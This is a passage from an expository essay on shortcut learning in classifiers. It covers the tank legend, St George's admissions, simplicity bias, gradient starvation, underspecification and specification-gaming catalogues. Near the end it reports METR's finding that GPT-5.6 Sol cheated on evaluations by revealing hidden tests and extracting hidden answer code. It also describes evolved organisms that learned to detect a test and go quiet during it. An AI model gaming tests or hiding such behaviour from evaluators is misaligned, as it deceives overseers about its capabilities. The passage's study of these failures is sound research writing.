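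Collier (2020) recalls walking past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications, and seeing questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter one applicant as a white man, and the score was 19. The same applicant entered as a non-white woman scored 37. Evans told him that the school would interview the white man and reject the non-white woman.

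This is the only case here where someone changed a person's recorded race and sex, kept everything else the same, and saw the decision change. Collier was writing 34 years later, but the 18-point gap equals the 15 points for race plus the three for sex. He had presumably read the commission's findings, so the match is not wholly independent. IEEE Spectrum describes the points as deducted, but on the scale Collier saw, a high score counted against the applicant.

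The school's use of race is therefore proven, and no heatmap was needed to find it because race was an entry on the screen. Staff filled it in using surname and birthplace as proxies. The program accurately reproduced the selectors' own grades, which already counted race and sex against applicants. In the tank story, by contrast, the labels were correct and the network learned a shortcut. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the St George's program added no new bias. It might have looked equally good if tested against selectors at another school, since 12% of the students at St George's had non-European names, compared with only 5% at Westminster Medical School.

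Later accounts increasingly describe Franglen's program as a learning machine. Buckley (2016), in *Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem*, retells what the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden said in 2010. In this account, the school "trained" the program on earlier years' admissions and it "learnt" to discriminate. Boing Boing (2025) likewise describes it as trained on historical data. These descriptions have some basis, because Franglen told an internal review that his rules came from data on past admissions, and he may have used statistics to set the weights. But the editorial describes a person adjusting a program, and doesn't mention a neural network. Franglen also finished the program in 1979, seven years before backpropagation, the training method that Harrowell mentions, became widely known.

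Harrowell's version also changes what the program was predicting. Franglen matched it to selectors' choices, whereas "successful students" suggests that it used data on exam results or careers. A school that heard this version might check whether its past students' results were a fair measure without examining how its selectors had chosen those students.

The AI Incident Database's copy of *A Blot on the Profession* dates the editorial to 1998 instead of 1988, and the database's entry for the case, *Incident 43*, gives 1998 as the year of the incident itself. The entry classifies the case as a failure of specification, meaning that the system did not behave as its designer intended. But Franglen wanted the program to make selection more consistent, which it probably did, and to imitate the selectors, which it also did.

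## Theory: why training picks the wrong cue, and what the cases share

The snow behind the wolves, the copyright tag on the horse pictures and the bubbles around Dietterich's insects all misled a classifier in the same way. In each case, at least two cues in the collected data predicted the label, and training rewarded right answers no matter which cue produced them. The classifier relied on the unintended cue because it was easier to learn or predicted the labels better. The St George's program doesn't fit this explanation, because it copied grades that were already unfair, so the fault was in its labels. The asthma case fits only partly, because the pattern would have held in other hospitals too.

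*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal version that splits the input into a core feature and a spurious feature. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but in use it carries none. This fits photographs in which trees partly hide the tanks, because brightness then helps classify the photographs where the tank is hard to see. But if every tank is in plain view, its shape already determines the label and brightness adds no information. Brightness would then not be spurious by this definition, even if a network used nothing else.

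If the false cue adds information, a good learner will use it, and the fault lies in the data. When the false cue is redundant, the network could rely on either cue, and something about the training determines which one it learns.

### Two cues in one photograph

A small calculation shows the first situation. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a tank and $-1$ for no tank. Let the brightness cue be $b = 3y + \varepsilon_1$ and the shape cue be $s = y + \varepsilon_2$, where the noise terms are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. This puts the tanks in the bright pictures, but the result is equivalent if they are in the dark ones. Brightness separates the classes three times as widely as shape, and the noise is equal, so the best linear rule gives brightness three times the weight and classifies a picture as a tank when $3b + s$ is positive.

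This total equals $10y$ plus noise with variance $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$, so the rule is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{10}{\sqrt{10}}\right) = \Phi(3.16) \approx 99.9\%.$$

Now suppose that the army uses the rule where brightness has nothing to do with tanks. Half the time, brightness happens to agree with the label and the rule does as well as before. The other half, brightness contributes $-9$ towards the right answer and shape only $+1$, which leaves $-8$. The accuracy is

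$$\tfrac12\left[\Phi(3.16) + \Phi(-2.53)\right] \approx 50.2\%.$$

Shape alone would have given an accuracy of $\Phi(1) \approx 84.1\%$. If brightness reverses and always points to the wrong class, the rule is right only 0.6% of the time.

Training worked correctly here and produced the best possible rule for the collected photographs. The rule also uses the tank's shape, which lowers the errors from about 13 to 8 in 10,000. A rule that used only shape would score 84.1% on the held-out test, so anyone choosing between the two rules by that score would choose the wrong one.

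More photographs from the same source would only pin down the weights 3 and 1 more exactly. The position is worse still if two cues always agree. Suppose that rules $A$ and $B$ give the same answer on every photograph the source can produce. Then each photograph adds the same amount to the loss of both, and so do a million photographs, in training or in a held-out test. If the rules disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of photographs, the chance of seeing at least one disagreement among $n$ is

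$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it takes about 3,000 photographs to reach a 95% chance. The chance is zero however many photographs there are if $\varepsilon = 0$.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) distinguishes $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of an outcome when somebody observes $X$, from $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$, the probability when somebody sets $X$. It notes that from observational data alone, a model can't determine which of the two it has learned. The pneumonia records had this kind of gap because they covered only patients in hospital.

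### Simple cues first

When either of two cues would fit the training data, the data can't explain why a network learns one rather than the other. The best-known explanation is *simplicity bias*, a tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Researchers had proposed this bias to explain why large networks do well on new data even though they could memorise their training examples. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues argued in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that it also does harm.

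Counting the straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate two classes by a cue gives a measure of the cue's simplicity that doesn't depend on what networks happen to learn. Average brightness needs only one piece, a single threshold. A harder cue might put the two classes in alternating bands along a line, and five bands need four thresholds.

They trained networks on artificial data with one simple cue and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which cues a trained network used, they shuffled a cue's values among the test examples, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded cues at once left it unchanged, even when there were 249 of them. The networks learned the banded cues perfectly when the simple cue was absent, so those cues were not too hard to learn.

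The same thing happened with pictures that each showed a handwritten digit above a photograph. The digit was always 0 for a car and 1 for a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. When one of these networks was trained on the photographs alone, it could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $k$ units, trained on data with one simple cue and one cue with three bands. After a few training steps, the weights on the simple cue are close to $2/\sqrt{k}$, while those on the banded cue are at most on the order of $1/(\sqrt{dk}\,\log d)$. The ratio between them grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, even if the banded cue separates the classes by a much wider margin.

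In their most worrying result, a simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while banded cues were always right. The networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on the held-out test. In the calculation with $b$ and $s$, the best rule for the data relied more on brightness because it was the stronger cue, but here the networks learned a cue that was weaker even on the collected data.

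It is less clear how far this applies to real cases. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious cues tend to be simple. The hypothesis is plausible for snow or brightness, but harder to judge for whatever lets a network recognise a patient's race in an X-ray. The Waterbirds network eventually learned something about the birds, so its bias was only partial.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the demonstrations of extreme bias used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. Simplicity has no agreed definition either. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several definitions that are not equivalent, and *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) mentions work that ties simplicity to a feature's size and position in the image. A hospital's metal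 token might count as simple by one of these measures but not by another.

### How one cue keeps out another

Simplicity bias may explain which cue a network learns first, but not why it fails to learn the second one afterwards. The usual loss for training a classifier is cross-entropy. For two classes, it charges each example $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ measures how strongly the network's output favours the right label. The size of the correction that the example sends back to the output is

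$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At $m = 0$, where the network favors neither class, this is 0.5. At $m = 5$ it is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. So if a network learns brightness first, and brightness alone brings most photographs to $m = 5$, further training on those photographs teaches it very little about shape.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this effect. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues analysed it further in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They write $s_1$ for the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^*$ for the trained network's response to the weaker one, and prove that

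$$\frac{dz_2^*}{ds_1^2} < 0.$$

Making the strong feature stronger therefore weakens the network's response to the other. The proof covers two classes and two features that occasionally occur in the same example, and it assumes a network so wide that its weights hardly change during training. Real networks are not like that, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the points slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, and the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard methods against overfitting made it use that coordinate again.

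Pezeshki and colleagues repeat a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can get every position in the book right by following the arrows. In their view, learning the arrows is harmful only because training then no longer pushes the network to learn chess, although the book contains everything it would need. Similarly, Geirhos and colleagues mention that an animal that already associates a flash of light with food may fail to learn a second signal that predicts the food equally well.

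If this account is right, keeping the network from becoming too confident should let it learn the second cue. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on the coloured digits by adding a penalty on large outputs, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat{y}\rVert^2$. Accuracy on the test with reversed colours rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. When they showed the network colours with no digits, it still classified them by colour, as an ordinary network did. But it had also learned the shapes, which outweighed colour whenever a digit was visible. This supports the proposed mechanism quite well. The accuracy figures deserve less trust because the test data helped the researchers choose the method's settings, as in other studies of the coloured digits.

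### Same training, different cues

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that training the same network twice often gives different results. This suggests that training doesn't always pick the simplest cue. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different classifiers with equally good held-out scores.

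They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on badly pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was a poor guide to its accuracy on the altered ones.

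The researchers also trained 100 classifiers based on BERT, a Google language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All of them matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But when the sentences paired occupations with "a man" or "a woman", some classifiers followed gender stereotypes much more closely than others. The correlation between their judgements and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. All 100 had the same training data and design, so neither made the stronger reliance on gender unavoidable.

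D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with "structural" failures, in which the best rule for the collected data has to use the false cue. They count the surgical ink beside moles as a structural failure, and the calculation with $b$ and $s$ is another example. When the failure is structural, every copy of a network should show much the same fault, whereas copies from an underspecified procedure may differ.

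This suggests training several copies of a network and comparing them on examples where the cues disagree. If the copies vary, the data didn't determine which cue to learn. If they agree, the data may still have left that open, because training can strongly favor one cue and make every copy fail in the same way. In Shah's experiments, all the networks relied on the simple cue although the other cues were at least as good.

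Geirhos and colleagues combine these accounts, arguing that how easily a network learns a solution depends on its architecture, its training data, its loss function and the procedure that adjusts its weights. These are good things to vary in an experiment. But they conclude that networks "always learn the easiest possible solution", which goes further than the evidence supports. The 100 BERT classifiers did not all learn the same solution, and the claim is nearly circular unless somebody measures how easy a solution is separately from whether networks learn it.

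### Theories that disagree

Two recent papers strengthen the case for a preference. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a label that depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input alone helps predict it, and adds a false cue that needs only one threshold. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, the false cue competes with the true pattern and eventually suppresses it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for another simplified model, that the network learns the false cue faster at the start of training.

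*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) disputes that the preference is fixed. SGD estimates each correction from a small random batch of examples, which makes the corrections noisy. In this paper's model, training on all the data at once favours shortcuts, but training on small batches favours the core features. This seems to conflict with the XOR result and with Shah's networks, which relied on the simple cue even though they were also trained with SGD. The theorems don't strictly contradict one another, because their assumptions differ, but they do show that a proof about one simplified network is weak evidence about networks in general.

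Researchers also disagree about where the bias comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work that traces it to how a network turns weights into a function rather than to training, because networks with random weights already favour simple functions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) changed the activation function, the rule by which each unit turns its weighted sum into an output. On pictures that combined digits with photographs, one activation function led the network to favour the digits and another led it to favour the photographs. Neither removed shortcut learning completely, but the result shows that SGD alone doesn't determine which cue a network learns.

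*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the bias as a trade-off between a rule's length and its accuracy. It treats learning as describing the labels in as few bits as possible, counting both the bits for the rule and the bits for correcting its mistakes. With little data, the total is smallest with a short rule that makes some mistakes. As the data grow, the corrections take more bits, so the total becomes smaller with a longer, more accurate rule.

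In the tank case, suppose for illustration that the brightness rule takes 20 bits to describe and a perfect tank detector takes 10,000.

- If brightness is wrong for 10% of photographs, the corrections cost 0.47 bits per photograph, and the tank detector becomes cheaper after about 21,000 photographs.
- If brightness is wrong for 0.135%, it takes about 670,000.
- If brightness is never wrong, the tank detector never becomes cheaper.

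Geirhos and colleagues write that adding more data rarely removes shortcuts. More data can still help, but only if some of it contradicts the shortcut. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on partly artificial data moved from one cue to the next in the order their theory predicted. This result is encouraging, but nobody knows how many bits a real network needs to represent a tank.

### Would a modern network learn the weather?

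Branwen argues in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that an image network trained by the normal methods of 2017 would be highly unlikely to fail in exactly the way the story describes. Those methods are still in use. They make a network unlikely to rely on overall brightness, but they are less effective against other cues.

Normalisation rescales the pixel values before training. If a program subtracts each photograph's own mean, a cloudy photograph averaging 90 and a sunny one averaging 150 both end up averaging 0, so average brightness no longer distinguishes them. But if it subtracts the mean of the whole collection, here 120, they end up at $-30$ and $+30$, as easy to tell apart as before. Neither method removes shadows, snow or a copyright tag.

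Augmentation adds randomly altered copies of the training pictures, such as brighter, darker, shifted or cropped ones. It weakens a cue only if the alterations are large compared with the difference between the classes. In the example with average brightness of 90 and 150, brightness also varies between photographs taken in the same weather, with a standard deviation of 10. If augmentation changes brightness by up to 20 points either way, with every change equally likely, the rule "tank if the mean is below 120" is still right for about 98% of the photographs. With changes of up to 100 points, it is right for about 65%, and the shape of a tank would probably be a better guide. Somebody also has to choose the alterations in advance, and people rarely think of altering the bubbles or the hospital token.

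A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture. Geirhos and colleagues say this would have kept their network from telling stars from moons by position. Branwen says such networks also tend to learn edges and shapes instead of overall averages. This is only a tendency, because a filter with nine equal weights computes local brightness, and many networks average their filters' outputs over the whole picture at the end. Convolution also doesn't stop a network from relying on texture, and a network that looks for edges can still rely on shadows, since they have edges too.

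A pretrained network first learns from a large general collection of images and then adapts to the new task. Branwen expects such a network to have already learned so much about edges and objects that it would hardly rely on brightness. But pretraining may also give it features that respond to snow, water or boats. The husky classifier's snow features came from a pretrained network, and the networks in the fisheries contest were also pretrained before they came to rely on the boats.

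Large, varied collections are best at removing correlations that come from accidents of sampling. If thousands of people photograph tanks in many places, the weather will no longer match the label. Correlations that exist in the world remain, such as cows usually standing on grass. A large training set also doesn't determine how a network will behave on unusual pictures. D'Amour and colleagues tested 30 copies of a network that had first trained on 300 million images. The copies averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with little difference between them. When the researchers drastically altered the contrast, the average fell to 46.2%, and the spread between copies was about 20 times as wide.

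Branwen's last point is that developers would notice the problem, because a brightness detector's filters should look like noise instead of edges, and the detector couldn't show where in the picture the tank was. Checking whether the network can locate the tank is a good test. The argument about filters conflicts with his point about pretraining. People often leave a pretrained network's early filters unchanged, so those filters would look normal whatever the later layers did with them.

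### Remedies and their limits

The calculation with $b$ and $s$ also shows what would help. The link between brightness and tanks has to be absent from the training data, or the training has to discount it, or somebody has to test the classifier on photos where the link doesn't hold.

Dietterich's advice to randomise works even on cues that nobody has thought of, but it depends on what the team randomises. Suppose the team has ten days, five of them cloudy, and picks five at random for photographing tanks. The chance that tanks and weather match perfectly is 2 in 252, or 0.8%. In another 20% of draws, four of the five tank days share the same weather. If the team has only one sunny day and one cloudy day, and photographs tanks on just one of them, tanks and weather always match perfectly, however many photographs it takes. The team would do better to photograph the wood with and without tanks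 on each day.

Many properties can't be randomised. Nobody can assign pneumonia to patients or move every cow to a beach. Randomising also can't protect against changes after the data is collected, such as a new camera.

Another remedy is to include photographs that break the correlation. In the table, brightness indicates the wrong class in a growing share of the training photographs. A linear rule is fitted to the full training set by least squares, which minimises the average squared error.

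| Training photographs with misleading brightness | Weight of brightness relative to shape | Accuracy when brightness agrees | Accuracy when brightness misleads | Accuracy when brightness is unrelated to tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 99.9% | 0.6% | 50.2% |
| 10% | 0.57 | 99.1% | 27.2% | 63.1% |
| 25% | 0.19 | 94.0% | 66.0% | 80.0% |
| 50% | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The first few exceptions change the weights a lot, but even with 10% exceptions, the rule is usually wrong on pictures where brightness is misleading. The repair will also look harmful on the held-out test, because accuracy on pictures like the original ones falls with each row of the table. Accuracy falls because shape is a noisy cue here. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that a repair need not lower the held-out score when the intended feature is enough on its own.

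People usually have to know the cue to collect such exceptions, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of cues, reaching 1,024 for ten yes-or-no cues. Balanced data may not be enough either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, a network can do worse on one group than another because that group's examples are more complex for that network.

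If the collection already contains a few exceptions, a team can give them more weight. Weighting the four combinations of tank and brightness equally gives the same least-squares rule as the last row of the table, if each combination has enough examples. Reweighting can't help in the standard tank story, where two of the four groups are empty. When 5% of one class breaks the correlation, each of those pictures has to count 19 times as much as the others in its class, so a few odd or mislabelled ones can have a large influence. The Waterbirds experiments also showed that a network that fits every training picture perfectly has little loss left to reweight.

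Two popular methods need fewer group labels or less retraining. Just Train Twice trains a network, finds the examples it got wrong, and trains again with more weight on them. This works if the first network learned the shortcut, because its mistakes are then mostly examples where the shortcut fails. Deep Feature Reweighting keeps the trained network and refits only its last layer on balanced data, which works if the earlier layers have already learned the intended feature. The XOR paper notes that neither assumption has a theoretical justification. It finds that the network learns the false cue first and that this cue then suppresses the true pattern, which supports the first assumption but casts doubt on the second.

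*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts are spread through the whole network, with early layers mostly picking up the false cue and later ones mostly losing the intended feature. This is another reason for caution about refitting one layer, since which layers to retrain would depend on the dataset and the network.

The penalty on large outputs needs no group labels during training. On the celebrity photographs, it raised accuracy for the worst group from 40.4% to 83.2%. Group DRO, which needs those labels, reached 87.8%. But Pezeshki and colleagues had to tune four settings to reach 83.2%, and a team that doesn't know the cue has no obvious way to choose the best settings.

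External testing can show whether a repair worked, but it misses any cue that recurs in the new data, and because of underspecification its result may not hold for a retrained network. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in diabetics, varying only the random starting weights in the final stage of training. The copies' scores varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test. A hospital that tests one copy on its own camera therefore can't assume that the next version will do as well there, even if the developer retrains it on the same data and gets the same held-out score.

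## Counts and catalogues: how often the cases are cited as warnings, and of what

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how often people cite the tank story, or any of the documented cases, as a warning. The nearest substitute is Branwen's collection in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, whose 2026 version quotes 22 tellings, the latest from 2017. The table sorts them by how each teller presents the story. It lists a telling as "fact" if the quoted passage expresses no doubt, and it counts Hubert Dreyfus's book separately from the paper he wrote with his brother.

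| Decade | Told as fact | Told as doubtful | Called a legend or myth | Called a parable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2000s | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2010s | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 13 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 22 |

More than half of the tellers present the story as fact. Later tellers were no more careful than earlier ones, even though the Dreyfus brothers had called the story a legend in 1992. Three of the 13 in the first column are fragments of books whose full text may contain a caveat. Without them, the figure is ten of 19. Editors don't seem to have helped, since seven of the ten books and book chapters tell the story as fact, compared with six of the other twelve sources. The numbers are small, and the collection is not a random sample. Branwen built it by searching the web and Google Books, and it leaves out several tellings, including the one in Defense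 One.

It also leaves out *The Future of Neural Networks* by Lakra, Prasad and Ramakrishna (2012), a hopeful survey in which they look forward to a humanoid robot that can think like a human. In a short section near the end, they warn that overconfidence in neural networks can lead to costly mistakes. Their only example is the tank story, which they tell as fact. They cite Fraser but omit his doubt about the story, and they reverse his weather, putting the tanks in sunshine.

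Defense One kept the caveat, but told the story in an article about why the American military had lost interest in neural networks. Leonid Perlovsky, a physicist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, recalled that in the 1990s the words "neural networks" were enough to get funding, but by 2008 he avoided them when he discussed money. The article says that sceptics cite the networks' failures as a reason to limit funding, and its next paragraph gives the tank story, which may never have happened, as an example. It doesn't name any official who used the story to argue against funding, and the one cancelled project it describes in detail, a monitor for tank engines, ended after a change in command.

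### Incident 29

Incident 29 in the AI Incident Database is the tank story. The description labels it potentially apocryphal, but the entry lists the United States Government as the system's alleged developer, deployer and injured party. Other fields on the same page list no identifiable victim and place the risk before deployment.

The entry dates the incident to 20 September 2011 and marks the date as not an estimate. According to Branwen's collection, Thom Blake wrote online that day that the story was probably apocryphal. The entry's three supporting reports are an essay in which Branwen argues that the event didn't happen as told, a note by the database's editors about doubtful entries, and a forum post about a talk on AI disasters. The extract from the forum post shown on the page is about a simulated space mission.

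In that note, the AI Incident Database (2022) explained that its editors had changed their definition of an incident and downgraded six entries to "issues". One was a set of computer-written Christmas carols, downgraded because it was deliberately funny. The editors also listed the tank story as a candidate for downgrading because it might be apocryphal. It was still classed as an incident in 2026, so counts of the database's incidents include it.

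### What a citation count would measure

Citation totals for the academic papers would be easy to collect but hard to interpret. The husky experiment is a small part of the paper in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, and researchers who use LIME cite that paper whether or not they are interested in the experiment. The review by Geirhos and colleagues is about shortcut learning itself, so its citations are more likely to concern shortcuts. A larger total for the husky paper would therefore not show that more people had used it as a warning. Finding that out would require reading and sorting the citing passages. The tank story has no original paper, so people who retell it variously cite Dreyfus, Fraser or Yudkowsky, and many cite nobody.

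Even a complete count would measure how popular a story is, not how often classifiers fail. The tank story has been told at least 22 times, though no one has confirmed that the failure happened. Dietterich's insect classifier did rely on bubbles, but Branwen's collection has only one short comment about it. To estimate how common the failure is, researchers would have to draw a random sample of classifiers in use and test each one on data collected elsewhere.

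### The lessons people draw

People who tell the tank story agree more on what happened than on what it teaches. Dreyfus and Dreyfus use it to show that networks lack common sense. They point out that a network that gives an unexpected answer has not exactly failed to generalise, since it may have been using a different definition of the category. They argue that a network would have to share the human brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialisation to generalise as people do.

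The story can't support this claim. A person who looked at the two piles of photographs without knowing their purpose might well describe them as "sunny" and "cloudy" too. The researchers knew that the pictures were about tanks, but the labels didn't give the network that information. Henderson and Rothe's demonstration with an ordinary image network also suggests that networks can recognise tanks without a human upbringing.

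In a book on God and science, Dennis Polis concluded from the tank story that training a network is mindless and that such networks don't explain awareness. N. Katherine Hayles found something hopeful in the story, writing that a device that sorts the world by its own categories might reveal things people had not perceived, though it might also become alien to them.

Fraser's moral is that networks are opaque. He wrote that nobody could really analyse an automatically trained network with more than a few dozen neurons. Null and Lobur, whose textbook follows his version, put the limit at 10 to 20. But the brightness rule needs only a single unit with equal weights, and a network that simple is about as easy to read as any. In Fraser's own version, somebody solves the mystery by looking at the photographs. Opacity could explain why the researchers took so long to notice the mistake, but it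 didn't cause it. The pneumonia models illustrate Fraser's point better, because the team could read the asthma rule in one model but had to guess whether the neural network had learned it.

At least five of the 22 tellers draw a lesson about data. Goodacre, Neal and Kell advised chemists who analyse spectra to choose training and test examples that vary in all the relevant ways. Pereira added that the same problem affects any model trained on data, including decision trees. Franklin and Crochat warned programmers against examples that share a prominent but irrelevant feature. This lesson fits the story best, because different photographs would have prevented the error. However, people may not know in advance what is relevant. Dietterich's students had no reason to think that bubbles were relevant until they saw the heatmap.

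Yudkowsky drew the most ambitious lesson from the story, warning that an advanced AI which learns its goals from examples may learn goals its makers didn't intend. The story supports the first step of this argument, that examples can fit more than one rule. The rest needs separate evidence, because a photograph classifier doesn't pursue goals. The army in the story also had time to find the fault and send the machine back, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about systems whose makers might not get a second attempt.

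### Biased data or a wrong objective

Branwen thinks this last use of the story points at the wrong danger. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* contrasts a system that does the right task badly, because people collected its data carelessly, with one that does the wrong task well, despite perfect data. It treats the second as worse, both because better data can't repair it and because a better algorithm pursues a wrong objective more effectively, so the harm grows with ability and may appear suddenly. Branwen also believes that wrong objectives are far more common than serious dataset bias, because people think about where their data come from but rarely about how bad each kind of mistake would be. The essay gives many examples but no counts, so this claim is a judgement.

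*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a clear case of a wrong objective. A simulated robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. A reward that also checked where the top face was would have prevented this.

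Krakovna and colleagues define "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. By that definition, biased photographs are also part of a bad specification, because they leave open whether the network should detect tanks or clouds. They also describe how designers build in false assumptions about details they never considered, such as a bug in a simulator. The weather on the day of the photographs would be another such detail.

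A little notation helps to locate the disagreement. Training makes the average loss on the collected data small,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

while the makers want a small value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell^*(f(x),y)\big].$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $P$ is the collection, $Q$ is the situations in which people will use the system, $\ell$ is the loss in the program and $\ell^*$ is how bad mistakes really are. In the tank story, $\ell$ is fine but $P$ differs from $Q$. When the objective is wrong, $\ell$ differs from $\ell^*$. Training doesn't reveal which problem is present, because in both cases it just lowers $\ell$ on $P$. The people repairing the system need to know, since they must collect new photographs in the first case and rewrite the loss in the second.

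Biased data can mislead a better learner more than a weaker one, which complicates Branwen's argument about ability. In the earlier calculation with brightness and shape, the best rule for the collected photographs fell to about chance once the weather no longer matched, while a cruder rule based on shape alone did far better. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about specifications in general, that a strong algorithm may find an intricate wrong solution that a weaker one would miss.

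Some failures are hard to place on either side. In June 2015 Google Photos labelled some Black people as gorillas. Branwen suggests two explanations, which could both be true. The training data may have contained too few dark-skinned faces, which would be dataset bias. The loss function may also have penalised this mistake no more than confusing two breeds of dog, although people would consider it far worse. Google didn't explain what had happened.

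### The catalogues

Krakovna began collecting examples of specification gaming in 2018 and had about 60 by April 2020. An April 2024 copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62, the newest from 2021. It credits 14 to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues about programs that improve designs by random variation and selection. Another nine link to the essay Branwen wrote to discredit the tank story, which ends with a long list of such cases.

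The catalogue doesn't keep to Branwen's distinction. In one entry, networks evolved to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones learned only the order of the examples, because the two kinds alternated. The objective was right, and shuffling the examples would have fixed the problem, so the case closely resembles the tank story. In another, a program meant to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, instead evolved a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Branwen also lists this case, and wonders whether to call it dataset bias, with the laboratory as the dataset.

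The quality of the evidence also varies. Many entries cite a paper, often with a video, and someone could repeat the experiment. But one entry cites a Hacker News comment about an image classifier that worked out the labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive. Another cites a Twitter post about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on the back. Branwen's own list includes three anecdotes from Alex Irpan, who warned that they were second-hand and that he had seen no videos of them. It also includes a plan for a Mars mission that made the supplies last by killing two of the crew, apparently the same mission that appears in the reports for Incident 29. These stories may well be true, but they reach readers in much the same way as the tank story did.

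The entries can't give a rate any more than the tellings of the tank story can, but they show that the behaviour occurs in many kinds of system and that one obvious repair can fail. In a 2001 experiment, a researcher tested digital organisms in isolation and deleted any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stay inactive during it. When he varied the test to make it harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some still passed.

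### GPT-5.6 Sol and the hidden tests

The problem can also affect the measurement of a leading model. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It counts a behaviour as cheating if it improves the score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task disallows. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

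The result depends on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, for the same model and runs. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Counting a cheated task as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, much as the tank network was credited with recognising tanks because of its results on the held-out test. But counting it as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving such tasks out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative ones, which is why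 the middle interval is so wide.

METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

The case supports Branwen's distinction in the dispute over terms. Collecting more representative tasks would not have stopped the model from reading the hidden tests, because the gap was between what the scoring program rewarded and what METR wanted to know. The case also fits poorly with the idea that the makers had left something unspecified. Where a task's instructions ruled out a method, the model could read the restriction, and only the scoring program failed to enforce it. The tank network was given no such instructions. METR adds, though, that the wording of the instructions and prompts can affect how often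 a model cheats.

METR was somewhat reassured that people had caught the models cheating, because this suggested that they would also catch worse tendencies. METR would be more worried if later models seemed to cheat much less, since they might only have learned to hide it. A low count of detected cheating could mean that models rarely cheat or that people are missing it, and a short list of known shortcuts is ambiguous in the same way.

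### Whether to keep telling the story

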